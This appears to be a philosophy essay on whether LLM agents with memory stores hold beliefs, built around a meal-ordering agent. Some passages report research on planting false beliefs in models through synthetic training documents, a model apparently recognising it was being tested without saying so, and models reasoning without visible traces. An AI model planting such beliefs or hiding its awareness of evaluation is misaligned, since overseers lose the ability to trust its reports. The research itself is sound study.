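Each d is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on one attribute, negative if A is worse. Each b is the weight that the model's past choices imply for that attribute. In an invented example, drug A is one level better on efficacy (weight 1.2), two levels better on durability (weight 0.4), one level worse on safety (weight 0.9) and equal on adherence. If b₀ is zero, the total is 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 1.1, which gives a 75 per cent chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most to the total, so it counts as the driver of the choice. If the model's stated reason is durability, that reason doesn't match the driver.

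On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one that drove its choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two leading attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42 per cent in those cases, compared with 11 per cent when one attribute was far ahead.

The formula only estimates which attribute drove a model's decision, so Freedman and Toni checked it by changing the problems. In 314 cases where the formula picked out a different attribute from the one the model had named, they removed one of the two and had the model choose again. Removing the formula's attribute changed the decision 59 per cent of the time, and removing the one the model had named changed it 36 per cent of the time. The stated reason often mattered, but less than the one the formula picked out.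 Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have only a weak form of belief, limited to the kind of decision they tested.

These models had all the ratings in the prompt too, so the experiment didn't test memory. But the same method would work on the meal agent. If the agent says it chose Dana's lunch because of her allergy, a developer can remove the allergy entry, repeat the order, and then do the same with the budget. If only removing the budget changes what the agent orders, its explanation was wrong.

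*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) comes a little closer to the memory case, because it put beliefs into the model's context. It compared what simulated people said about trust with what they did in a Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Some Llama models became more consistent when the context included beliefs they had stated themselves. Beliefs the researchers imposed tended to make models less consistent. If the same is true of newer models, an agent might act more reliably on a note it wrote itself than on one a developer wrote. The study suggests models with extended reasoning may be more consistent in general.

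A developer could add a memory store to Yamin and colleagues' design. The store would hold the facts about each patient, the model would give a probability in one session and a decision in another, and a log would record which entries the program retrieved each time. If the model's stated probabilities and decisions conflicted only when the two sessions retrieved different entries, the fault would be in how the program searches the store. If they conflicted just as often when the entries were the same, the fault would be in how the model uses what it reads, and reorganising the store wouldn't fix it.

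## Can an agent believe something it never stored?

The meal agent never orders satay for Dana, although no entry mentions satay. If someone asks why, it replies that satay sauce contains peanuts and Dana is allergic to them. So the agent acts on at least two pieces of information that a text search of its files would miss. The model learned in training that the sauce contains peanuts, and it follows from this and the peanut entry that Dana should not have satay.

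A representationalist can try to explain the conclusion about Dana as a by-product of a stored sentence. That explanation won't work for the fact about satay sauce, which doesn't depend on any stored entry. If the agent believes this fact, then either some of its beliefs are representations inside the model, or belief doesn't require a representation.

### Beliefs that follow from stored ones

In the late 1970s, representationalists noticed a problem with people's unstored beliefs. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* illustrates it with the example of Cynthia, who has a few beers in her fridge. She presumably believes that the fridge holds fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on, but she can't have a separate representation for each of these beliefs.

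Representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores explicitly, from tacit beliefs, which it can quickly derive from the core ones. Their theory becomes:

A person believes P if and only if they have a stored representation from which P is swiftly derivable.

Cynthia's core belief might be that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. If she knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer, she also tacitly believes that there is cheap beer in the fridge. In the same way, the meal agent could tacitly believe that Dana should not have satay.

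This definition counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and the digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 isn't divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in seconds, but Schwitzgebel thinks that most people don't believe it until they do the sum, and are only disposed to believe it before then.

An agent can also fail to draw a conclusion that its entries imply. Suppose one entry records that Lotus fries its spring rolls in peanut oil whenever its usual supplier is closed, and another records that the supplier closes on the first Monday of each month. Together with Dana's peanut entry, these imply that she should not have the spring rolls on those Mondays. A capable model with all three entries in its context would infer this quickly. But if the search returns only Dana's peanut entry, the agent will order her the spring rolls.

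Contradictions make it even harder to count whatever follows from an agent's stored sentences as something it believes, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the store contains both "Dana has a food allergy" and "Dana has no food allergy". The first sentence implies that either Dana has a food allergy or Paris is in Japan. The second rules out the allergy, so Paris is in Japan. No one would say that the agent believes this, even though it follows in two short steps.

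A representationalist could count as tacit beliefs only the conclusions that the agent would draw in its ordinary work from the entries its search would retrieve. This keeps the belief about satay and excludes the ones about spring rolls and the submarine. But it makes the agent's tacit beliefs depend on the search and the model as well as the store. If a developer switched to a weaker model that couldn't identify the ingredients of satay sauce, the agent would lose its tacit belief about Dana and satay, even though its files hadn't changed.

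Dispositionalists don't need the distinction between core and tacit beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's account, believing something already includes being ready to draw obvious conclusions from it. Dispositionalists still have to distinguish believing something from being disposed to start believing it, and Schwitzgebel grants that the border is fuzzy. With an agent, one could check whether it avoids satay immediately or only after long written reasoning.

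Schwitzgebel also argues that the line between core and tacit beliefs has no practical importance and that psychologists could hardly test for it. They might compare how fast Cynthia answers questions about beer and about Lucky Lager, but any difference in speed could come from how long she takes to process the words.

He seems right about people, but a memory store is different because a developer can see that the file has a peanut entry and no satay entry. Whether an entry was stored can affect what the agent does later. Suppose a doctor confirms that Dana has outgrown her allergy, and the developer deletes the peanut entry. If the agent avoided satay only because of that entry, it will now order satay for her. If it had once saved "No satay for Dana" as a separate note, it may keep refusing.

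### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

Suppose Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer. We could explain this by her belief that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, or that there is beer where her roommate usually puts it. Which representations caused her to get up? Schwitzgebel calls this question the Problem of Causal Specification. He conservatively estimates that there are a billion candidates, assuming the contents can vary in nine respects, such as brand, number, price and location, with ten possible values for each.

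The industrial-strength theory, with its theses of Kinematics and Specificity, implies that some exact set of these representations caused Cynthia to go to the kitchen, whether it contained one of them, 37 or 814,406. Schwitzgebel thinks the question of which set it was is a pseudo-problem, and that her trip, like the First World War, has no single precisely correct explanation. If someone said she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to scan her brain and correct them by saying the real cause was her belief that there was Lucky Lager in the door.

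A representationalist could say that the scan would only make the explanation more precise. That is fair, but the theory still implies that a most precise explanation exists.

Another reply is that Cynthia has one rich representation, something like a labelled map of her kitchen, and that all billion sentences are rough descriptions of it. Schwitzgebel objects that too much can be derived from a map. A map that contains a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but a person who has never studied geometry doesn't believe this just because she has the map. Cynthia also couldn't attend to the whole map at once, so we would have to ask which parts of it she used, and the original problem would return.

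An agent's log seems to solve half of this problem. The store has one sentence about Dana's allergy, not a billion variations on it, and the log shows that the program retrieved it before the agent ordered. But the log doesn't show what the model took from that sentence. The agent may have avoided satay because Dana is allergic to peanuts, because she can't eat any nuts, or because someone in the group has a peanut allergy. Deleting the entry, as in the experiments on agents' notes, wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three depend on that entry.

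Other orders can help. The table shows what the agent would do on each explanation, if everything else were equal.

| What the agent acted on | Cashew chicken for Dana | Satay for Tom | Peanut brittle for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is allergic to peanuts | Orders it | Orders it | Avoids it |
| Dana can't eat any nuts | Avoids it | Orders it | Avoids it |
| Someone in the group has a peanut allergy | Orders it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
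| Dana should not have satay | Orders it | Orders it | Orders it |

These tests can rule out many contents but never leave exactly one. "Dana is allergic to peanuts" and "Dana is allergic to peanuts and was allergic last week" would lead the agent to make the same lunch choices. A dispositionalist can accept this. Schwitzgebel compares attributing a belief to sketching the outline of a complicated shape, where several sketches can be good enough and the best one depends on its purpose. A representationalist who wants a single answer has to look inside the model.

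### Facts learned in training

A dispositionalist can tell whether the agent believes that satay sauce usually contains peanuts from what it says, orders and infers. Smolin and Wilder attributed beliefs to models in a similar way, without looking for any stored sentence. In one version of their analysis, the degree of belief z that they inferred from a model's answers predicts a yes-or-no decision as follows:

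log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

Here t is the probability at which the instructions imply the model should act. If the instructions make a missed illness twice as bad as a false alarm, t is one third. The numbers α and β describe how the model turns beliefs into decisions. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β in two areas, such as kidney screening and the game Werewolf, and used them to predict decisions in a third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. This is good evidence that the models act as if they have a degree of belief about each case, but it doesn't show what inside them produces this behavior.

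A representationalist needs to know where in a model to look for beliefs, and the two candidates are its weights and its activations. The weights stay the same from one call to the next, while the activations are temporary patterns of numbers that the model computes as it processes a particular text. The weights are more like what a person has in memory, and the activations are more like what is currently on her mind. Goldstein and Levinstein's argument that models represent the world is about activations, not weights.

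But the activations last only during processing, so they can't preserve the fact about satay sauce overnight. The weights preserve it, but no one can search them for a sentence. Training also adjusts the weights in many small steps, so there may never have been a moment when the fact was added. The weights therefore fit the representationalist theses of Presence and Discreteness much less well than the memory store does.

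Developers can still put a chosen fact into the weights. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how to do this by training models on made-up documents that support a false claim. The training worked best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Their realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of their sources had little effect. If a developer trained a model this way on documents saying that Lotus makes its satay sauce with cashews, the agent might treat that as fact even with no record of it in its files.

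### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

To look for beliefs in activations, researchers often use a probe, a small separate program that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something from them. To build a truth probe, they run many true and false statements through the model, record the activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and fit the weights of a formula. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum:

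score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A high score means "true" and a low score means "false". The weights w₁ to wₙ define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call the model's truth direction.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a probe for the Othello model that learned the game from lists of moves. Using only the model's activations, the probe classified each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But this accuracy doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board. The activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from that list.

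In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a representation that a probe finds as belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the facts. True beliefs would help to explain why models perform so well. But on any list of well-established facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell built probes using statements like "Paris is the capital of France", none of them negated. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on common facts with negations added, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that they weren't detecting truth.

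Coherence requires the readings to be roughly consistent, to hold when a sentence is reworded, and to extend to combinations of sentences. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't represent it as both even and odd. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, because a model that tracked what most Westerners believe could also pass.

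Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects, such as geography and food. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently in every subject might still have beliefs, but a probe built on geography would not reveal what it believed about food. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from a study in which the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities.

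The last condition, use, comes closest to what representationalists mean by playing the role of a belief. The model has to rely on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then shift its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Use is hard to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help a model whether it is trying to deceive or to be honest.

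Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that every believer must have such a representation. They recommend looking inside models because models' behaviour gave little evidence of belief. In 2024, they could say that models only output text and did no long-term planning. Agents now work towards goals for hours, so their behaviour provides far more evidence, and there is less reason to rely on probes alone.

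### What probes have found

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions using linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, which every layer of the model reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones.

Large models did well on accuracy. When Mendozza and Søgaard pushed activations along the directions their probes had found, the models' behaviour reliably changed, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes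 on some standard theories, including minimal functionalism.

These findings make it hard to dismiss the idea that models track truth and rely on it, but they are weaker evidence about any particular belief. To find out whether the model represents "satay sauce contains peanuts" as true, a researcher gives it that sentence and reads the activations, which shows how the model classifies the sentence after reading it. When the agent chooses Dana's lunch, no one has given it the sentence, and it may never form a representation with exactly that content. Shifting the activations along the truth direction doesn't settle whether it does, because that direction is meant to be the same for every statement.

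Truth probes may also track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns. The paper tested them on false claims that people once believed, which sound more plausible than most falsehoods. A separate probe could tell these from claims that were considered false even then, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. So a model can distinguish "people accepted this" from "this is true", and researchers have to check which of the two their probe has found.

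### How well can researchers read a model's activity?

Newer methods can sometimes identify a particular step in a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of activity that tends to make the model output that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active, even if the model never outputs them. Anthropic calls this collection of patterns the J-space.

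In one experiment, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active partway through, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. "Spider" connects the web to the number of legs much as "peanuts" connects satay to Dana's allergy. Someone could look for the pattern for "peanuts" when the model reads "chicken satay" on a menu, replace it with the pattern for "cashews", and see whether the agent then orders the dish for Dana.

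Another Anthropic experiment supports the idea of a reusable representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so Claude seems to have used the same internal item for all four answers.

In a similar experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The information that the text was Spanish must have reached the continuation by another route. If Claude believed that the passage was in Spanish, no single representation caused all the behavior associated with that belief. Perhaps the Problem of Causal Specification has an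 answer for particular outputs, but the answer can differ from one output to the next.

The J-lens also misses a lot. The J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude almost entirely lost the ability to do multi-step reasoning, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. So an agent might use a simple fact about satay without "peanuts" appearing in the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper on this work, describes the lens as approximate and incomplete, and notes that it finds only concepts that match a single token (a word or part of a word).

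A list of words isn't a list of beliefs, either. "Dana" and "peanuts" might both be active whether the model represents her as allergic to peanuts or as fond of them. In a preliminary October 2026 update in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that an improved lens finds the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, but its output is still a list of words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get full descriptions instead. They train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported this finding. However,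 the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. If the method produced "Dana can't have satay", a researcher would still have to check whether the agent was using that information.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more ambitious tool, a "thought log" that would list as many as possible of a system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. An agent's ordinary log lists the entries the program retrieved, so it would show the peanut entry and nothing about satay. A thought log should include both. But its designers would have to decide which of many similar sentences about Dana and satay to list. If several would work equally well, the log would be a useful summary of the agent's state, not an inventory of separate items inside it.

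No one can produce such a log yet. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers have moved from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely to work that can help with safety sooner. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers therefore can't count on finding "satay contains peanuts" in the text an agent writes before it orders. Lindsey thinks such changes make it more urgent to improve tools that inspect activations directly.

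### Beliefs outside the memory store

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory. This works best for facts like Dana's allergy, which the model can't get from anywhere else, but it leaves out far too much of what the agent believes. An agent with nothing stored in memory would still avoid satay for a customer who mentioned a peanut allergy in the current message, and no Smallville agent needed a memory entry saying that refrigerators keep food cold.

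A representationalist can accept this by counting some of the model's activations as beliefs and treating other beliefs as tacit. But the more of an agent's beliefs are missing from its files, the less we can learn about them by searching those files, and the more we have to rely on its behavior or on imperfect readings of its activations.

The location of a belief also affects how a developer can correct it. If the peanut entry is wrong, the developer can edit it. If the model wrongly learned in training that satay sauce is made with almonds, there is no entry to edit, but the developer can retrain the model, or save an entry with the right ingredients and check that the agent follows the entry instead of its training.

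## Who or what would hold the belief?

In the sentence "The meal agent believes that Dana is allergic to peanuts", "the meal agent" could refer to the language model, which also works for many other customers, or to the character the model plays, a helpful assistant who looks after the office's lunches. It could also refer to the whole system, which consists of the model, the memory store and the program that connects them. Representationalists have to say which of these stands in the belief relation to the stored entry, and dispositionalists have to say whose dispositions they are describing.

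### Could it be the model?

The model is a poor candidate for holding beliefs about Dana. It has information about her only while her entry is in its context, and it may be working for another office at the same moment. Suppose one office's stored memory is that Lotus makes its satay sauce with peanuts, and another's is that Lotus uses cashews. The model will keep the satay away from people with peanut allergies in the first office and order it for them in the second, so it doesn't fit the profile for either belief.

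*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons David Chalmers gives for denying that we talk to a model when we use a chatbot. A model is an abstract function, which need never run on a computer. It also doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves in very different ways in different contexts. A copy of the model on a particular computer isn't abstract, but one computer can process many conversations at once, and successive steps of a single conversation may run on computers in New York, Texas and California.

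Even on general subjects, a model may have no views of its own. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that models learn from text by people who disagree with one another. To show the consequences, he invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict their text without author labels.

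The network then produced its own articles, of which 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent fitted a B-type author, and the rest fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. He concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent view of its toy world, though it can imitate authors who do. On his account, beliefs exist only for the individual agents that a model represents in a given context.

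His argument is strongest where the people who wrote the training text disagree, but few people write that satay sauce contains no peanuts. Also, after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, partly to make it behave like one consistent assistant. So we could say that the model believes the fact about satay while something else believes the fact about Dana. But choosing Dana's lunch requires both facts, which is a reason to look for a single believer of both.

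### Could it be the whole system?

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks that the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a model can do more. A bare model only returns probabilities for the next piece of text, and Shanahan finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something so passive. For him, the word belongs with creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look. A simple chatbot can't, but systems that take in images, fetch web pages or control a robot come progressively closer. A meal agent that opens a menu, finds peanuts in the pad thai and picks another dish is doing something like looking in the pot. Shanahan is recommending a way to use the word and makes no claim about what belief really is.

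Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Amazon may run your cart on computers all over the world, but it is still one real cart, and you can rely on it to keep its contents. Chalmers says that threads have "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes P, whether or not the system really believes it. The term has much the same purpose as Schwitzgebel's belief*.

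A single conversation is too short-lived to hold a belief about Dana's allergy, which the agent may learn of in March and need in June. The whole system lasts longer, because the store carries the fact from one conversation to the next, but a lasting store doesn't guarantee a unified agent. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) distinguish between facts that are each active at some point in the same period and facts that are active together when the agent chooses what to do. Suppose the peanut entry is in the context at 11:00 but gone by 11:05, when the instruction to order safe lunches arrives. A log of the morning will show both, but the agent will not have used them together in any choice. They propose scores for measuring this from an agent's logs, to separate agents that merely talk like a stable self from those whose organisation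 supports one.

### Otto's notebook

The whole system can hold the belief only if a text file outside the model can be part of a believer. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that it can. In its example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has a mild form of Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

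They don't think that everything a person writes down is a belief. They point to four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

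Agents vary in how well they meet the first condition. Claude Code meets it well with the beginning of its index, which it loads into every session. The Smallville program searches an agent's memory constantly, but the condition requires the agent to consult relevant information, and the search can repeatedly miss the peanut entry.

An agent can access its stored memories quickly, but its access can be narrower than Otto's. If Otto doesn't find the museum under M in his notebook, he can try A for art or leaf through the whole book. A model that receives only the five highest-scoring entries can't look further unless its program lets it search again. A model that can open files itself has wider access, but only if something in its context gives it a reason to open the right one.

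Many agents trust their stored text too readily, as the web-browsing agents did when they followed plausible but false advice. But trust can depend on the stakes, as when Claude Opus 4.8 declined to pay refunds that it had quoted correctly. Such caution needn't disqualify an agent's entries as beliefs. Otto would presumably hesitate if he read in his notebook that he should hand a stranger $500, but he could still believe the entry about the museum.

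The condition about past acceptance causes the most trouble. If a model reads Dana's message and writes "Dana is allergic to peanuts" in its notes, that looks something like acceptance, though perhaps not conscious acceptance. But the Smallville program saves every observation automatically, and the researchers wrote John Lin's first memories before he had done anything, so few of those first memories count as his beliefs under this condition. Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires past acceptance, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Without the condition, though, a sentence that a stranger typed into the memory store can count as one of John's beliefs.

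A common objection to the argument about Otto is that, before he looks, he believes only that the address is in his notebook. He then reads it and forms a new belief about the museum, just as he might from a street sign. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds an unnecessary step, since nobody explains Inga's trip by saying she believed the address was in her memory and then looked it up there. Otto uses his notebook so routinely that he doesn't think about it either. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he and Otto have different beliefs about where the museum is.

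The reply fits some agents better than others. In Smallville, the program finds the entries and puts them in the context without the model having to request them. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model has to look through its folder and open a file, which is close to the two steps in the objection. If the believer is the whole system, though, the folder is already inside it, as Inga's memory is inside her, and no boundary like Otto's skin separates the believer from the folder.

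Clark and Chalmers start with Otto, who obviously has a mind, and ask how far it extends, but whether a language agent has a mind at all is part of the dispute. Their argument removes one objection to treating entries as beliefs, that the text is outside the model, but gives no positive reason to think that the system believes anything. Gertler also separates two claims in their paper. The first is that a device such as a calculator clipped to a person's belt can be part of how that person thinks. The second, which she considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside the person's brain. Someone could similarly accept that the memory search is part of how the agent reaches its decisions but deny that the entries are its beliefs.

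### A new model

Suppose the office switches the meal agent to another company's model but leaves the store and the program unchanged. On the crude view that storage is enough for belief, the agent's beliefs about Dana haven't changed. On dispositionalism and better versions of representationalism, whether they have changed depends on what the new model does with the entries.

Beckmann and Butlin think that, at least if representationalism is true, a conversation that switches models partway through probably involves two minds, one after the other. The new model can't use the old one's cache of the text, so it has to read the text again and build its own. In one experiment they describe, Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude started the line, a representation of "rabbit" became active and helped to steer the line towards that ending.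 If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Chalmers disagrees, because a thread can continue when another model takes over the conversation.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) also think the believer can survive, because they identify it with the character. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, whose name and role pass from one man to another. The character continues as long as each new man can play the part well enough. They are answering Jonathan Birch, who argues that a chatbot's apparent persistence is an illusion because only a written record connects one step with the next. Birch compares this to a doctor taking over a patient using the previous doctor's notes. Keeling and Street accept that the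 new doctor isn't a continuation of the old one, but point out that two copies of one model are far more alike than two doctors.

The cache matters less for beliefs about Dana than for the rhyme, because the agent starts each session with a fresh context even when the model stays the same. Between sessions, it has only its stored text and the way the model would interpret it. Whether the beliefs survive a change of model therefore depends on whether the new model would read and use the entries as the old one did. Suppose the old model recorded the allergy as "D: no PN" and always took "PN" to mean peanuts. If the new model takes it to mean pine nuts, it will stop ordering pesto for Dana, which contains pine nuts, and start ordering satay, which contains peanuts. A dispositionalist would say that the system has lost one belief and gained another, although nobody has edited the store. A representationalist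 who thinks that an entry's content depends on its use can agree.

### A shared store

Suppose the meal agent shares its store with an agent that books the office's travel. Dana tells the meal agent about her peanut allergy, and it saves the peanut entry. On the crude view, both agents believe that Dana has the allergy as soon as the entry is saved. On the other views, the travel agent believes this only if its own search would find the entry when it matters, for example when it chooses an in-flight meal, so one agent could easily have the belief while the other doesn't.

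If both agents use the entry properly, one sentence in one file serves as a belief for both. That sounds strange because no two people share a piece of brain, but Clark and Chalmers suggest something similar when they say that a waiter at your favourite restaurant might hold some of your beliefs about your favourite meals.

Corrections show a larger difference from people. If Dana tells the travel agent that she has outgrown her allergy and it updates the entry, the meal agent will start ordering her satay without having been told anything. Both theories imply that both agents' beliefs have changed. It is reasonable to count the two programs as one agent with two jobs if they share all their information and pursue the same goals. It is less reasonable if the travel agent works to a budget that the meal agent can't access, and saves money by choosing meals that the meal agent would reject,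 because they then behave like different agents despite sharing a memory.

### An edited entry

Tom is tired of peanut-free lunches, so he opens the agent's memory file and changes "Dana is allergic to peanuts" to "Dana is allergic to pineapple". He doesn't believe the new sentence. His edit doesn't change the model's weights, and the model won't read the sentence until somebody orders lunch. If only a model's activations can be beliefs, no belief has changed yet. If the believer is the character the model plays, Tom has changed part of what defines that character while the model isn't playing it.

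If the believer is the whole system, its belief changed as soon as Tom saved the file, provided the search would find the new entry and the model would act on it. Representationalists can point to the new sentence, and dispositionalists to the system's new disposition to order Dana satay and keep pineapple out of her lunch. But if a second entry mentions her peanut allergy, Tom may have changed one entry without removing the system's belief that she has the allergy.

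Otto's fourth condition would exclude the pineapple entry, since the agent never accepted it. But the condition gives an awkward result for people. If a prankster changes 53rd Street to 51st in Otto's notebook and Otto sets off for 51st Street, the obvious explanation is that he believes the museum is there, even though he never accepted that address. It seems better to use past acceptance to judge whether a belief is well founded and who is to blame for it. On that approach, the agent believes that Dana is allergic to pineapple but has no good grounds for the belief, and Tom is to blame.

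### Are the entries a script?

John Lin's biography could be read as notes to an actor. This suggests a different account, in which stored memories are a script the model uses to portray someone. An actor can refuse peanuts on stage because the play requires it, then eat some in the dressing room. Perhaps the model similarly produces whatever a careful assistant with a note about Dana's allergy would write, and nothing in the system believes the note.

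Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026) compares several accounts of this kind. What they call the simulator view, which they find in Shanahan and colleagues (2023), says we can explain a chatbot's behaviour by the beliefs of the character it plays without attributing them to the model, just as we can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he believed Polonius was Claudius. On this view, the model, unlike an actor, has no beliefs or aims of its own behind the role. The persona selection view adds a mechanism. Models learn from their training text to simulate many characters, and further training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. The Anthropic researchers who proposed this view leave open whether the model is like an actor who could drop the role or is only the machinery that produces the characters.

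The meal agent's character gets Dana a real lunch, while a character in a play has no effect outside the play. That difference alone doesn't give the agent's character beliefs, because an actor's performance also has real effects. Keeling and Street ask whether we need the character's beliefs to predict what will happen. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a long-winded bard. We can predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want, but we can predict it at least as well from what Roberta and Callum want, including the moments when they stop to argue about the rules. We therefore don't need to count the queen and the bard as two extra minds.

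With a chatbot, they argue, nobody occupies Roberta's position. The model has no unified psychology apart from the character, so the character's beliefs and desires give the best practical predictions. They conclude that the character plausibly has a mind, if being predictable in this way is enough for having one. A representationalist would require more than predictability, but some evidence about models' internal activity also favours the character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a pattern of activity that tracks which tasks a model prefers. In the default assistant, it is strong for creative writing and weak for writing phishing emails, but when the model takes on an "evil" persona, it becomes strong for phishing. Another study they cite found that a model's representation of whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. So if a probe shows that a model represents "Dana is allergic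 to peanuts" as true, it may be detecting what the character takes to be true.

Simon Goldstein, in a comment on pauldfr's blog, suspects that much of the talk about role play comes from looking for a single set of beliefs that belongs to the model. He would instead attribute beliefs to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. On that approach, it isn't a problem that the same model plays a different character in another conversation.

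Berger and Dung warn that playing a role is hard to distinguish from having the mental states, and that it is often unclear what a role-play account predicts. For a dispositionalist, the important question is how stable the role is. If the agent keeps peanuts out of Dana's lunch whatever the menu, the wording of the request or the mood of the person asking, it has the relevant dispositions, whether or not we call them a performance. If a single message such as "stop pretending to be careful" gets it to order the peanut satay, its dispositions were not stable enough for belief.

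### Puppets and puppeteers

The theories on which language agents have beliefs may also imply that characters in novels have them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who decides exactly what each of her characters believes and wants, then works out step by step what each would do. The beliefs she gives them affect what happens in the story, much as Isabella's goal of holding a party affected what happened in Smallville.

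To exclude such characters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a marionette. However complex its movements, few people would attribute beliefs to it, because the explanation for everything it does runs through the puppeteer's thoughts about what it does. They suggest a general condition, which in simplified form reads:

A thing has beliefs only if we can explain its behaviour without referring to another thing's mental states about that very behaviour.

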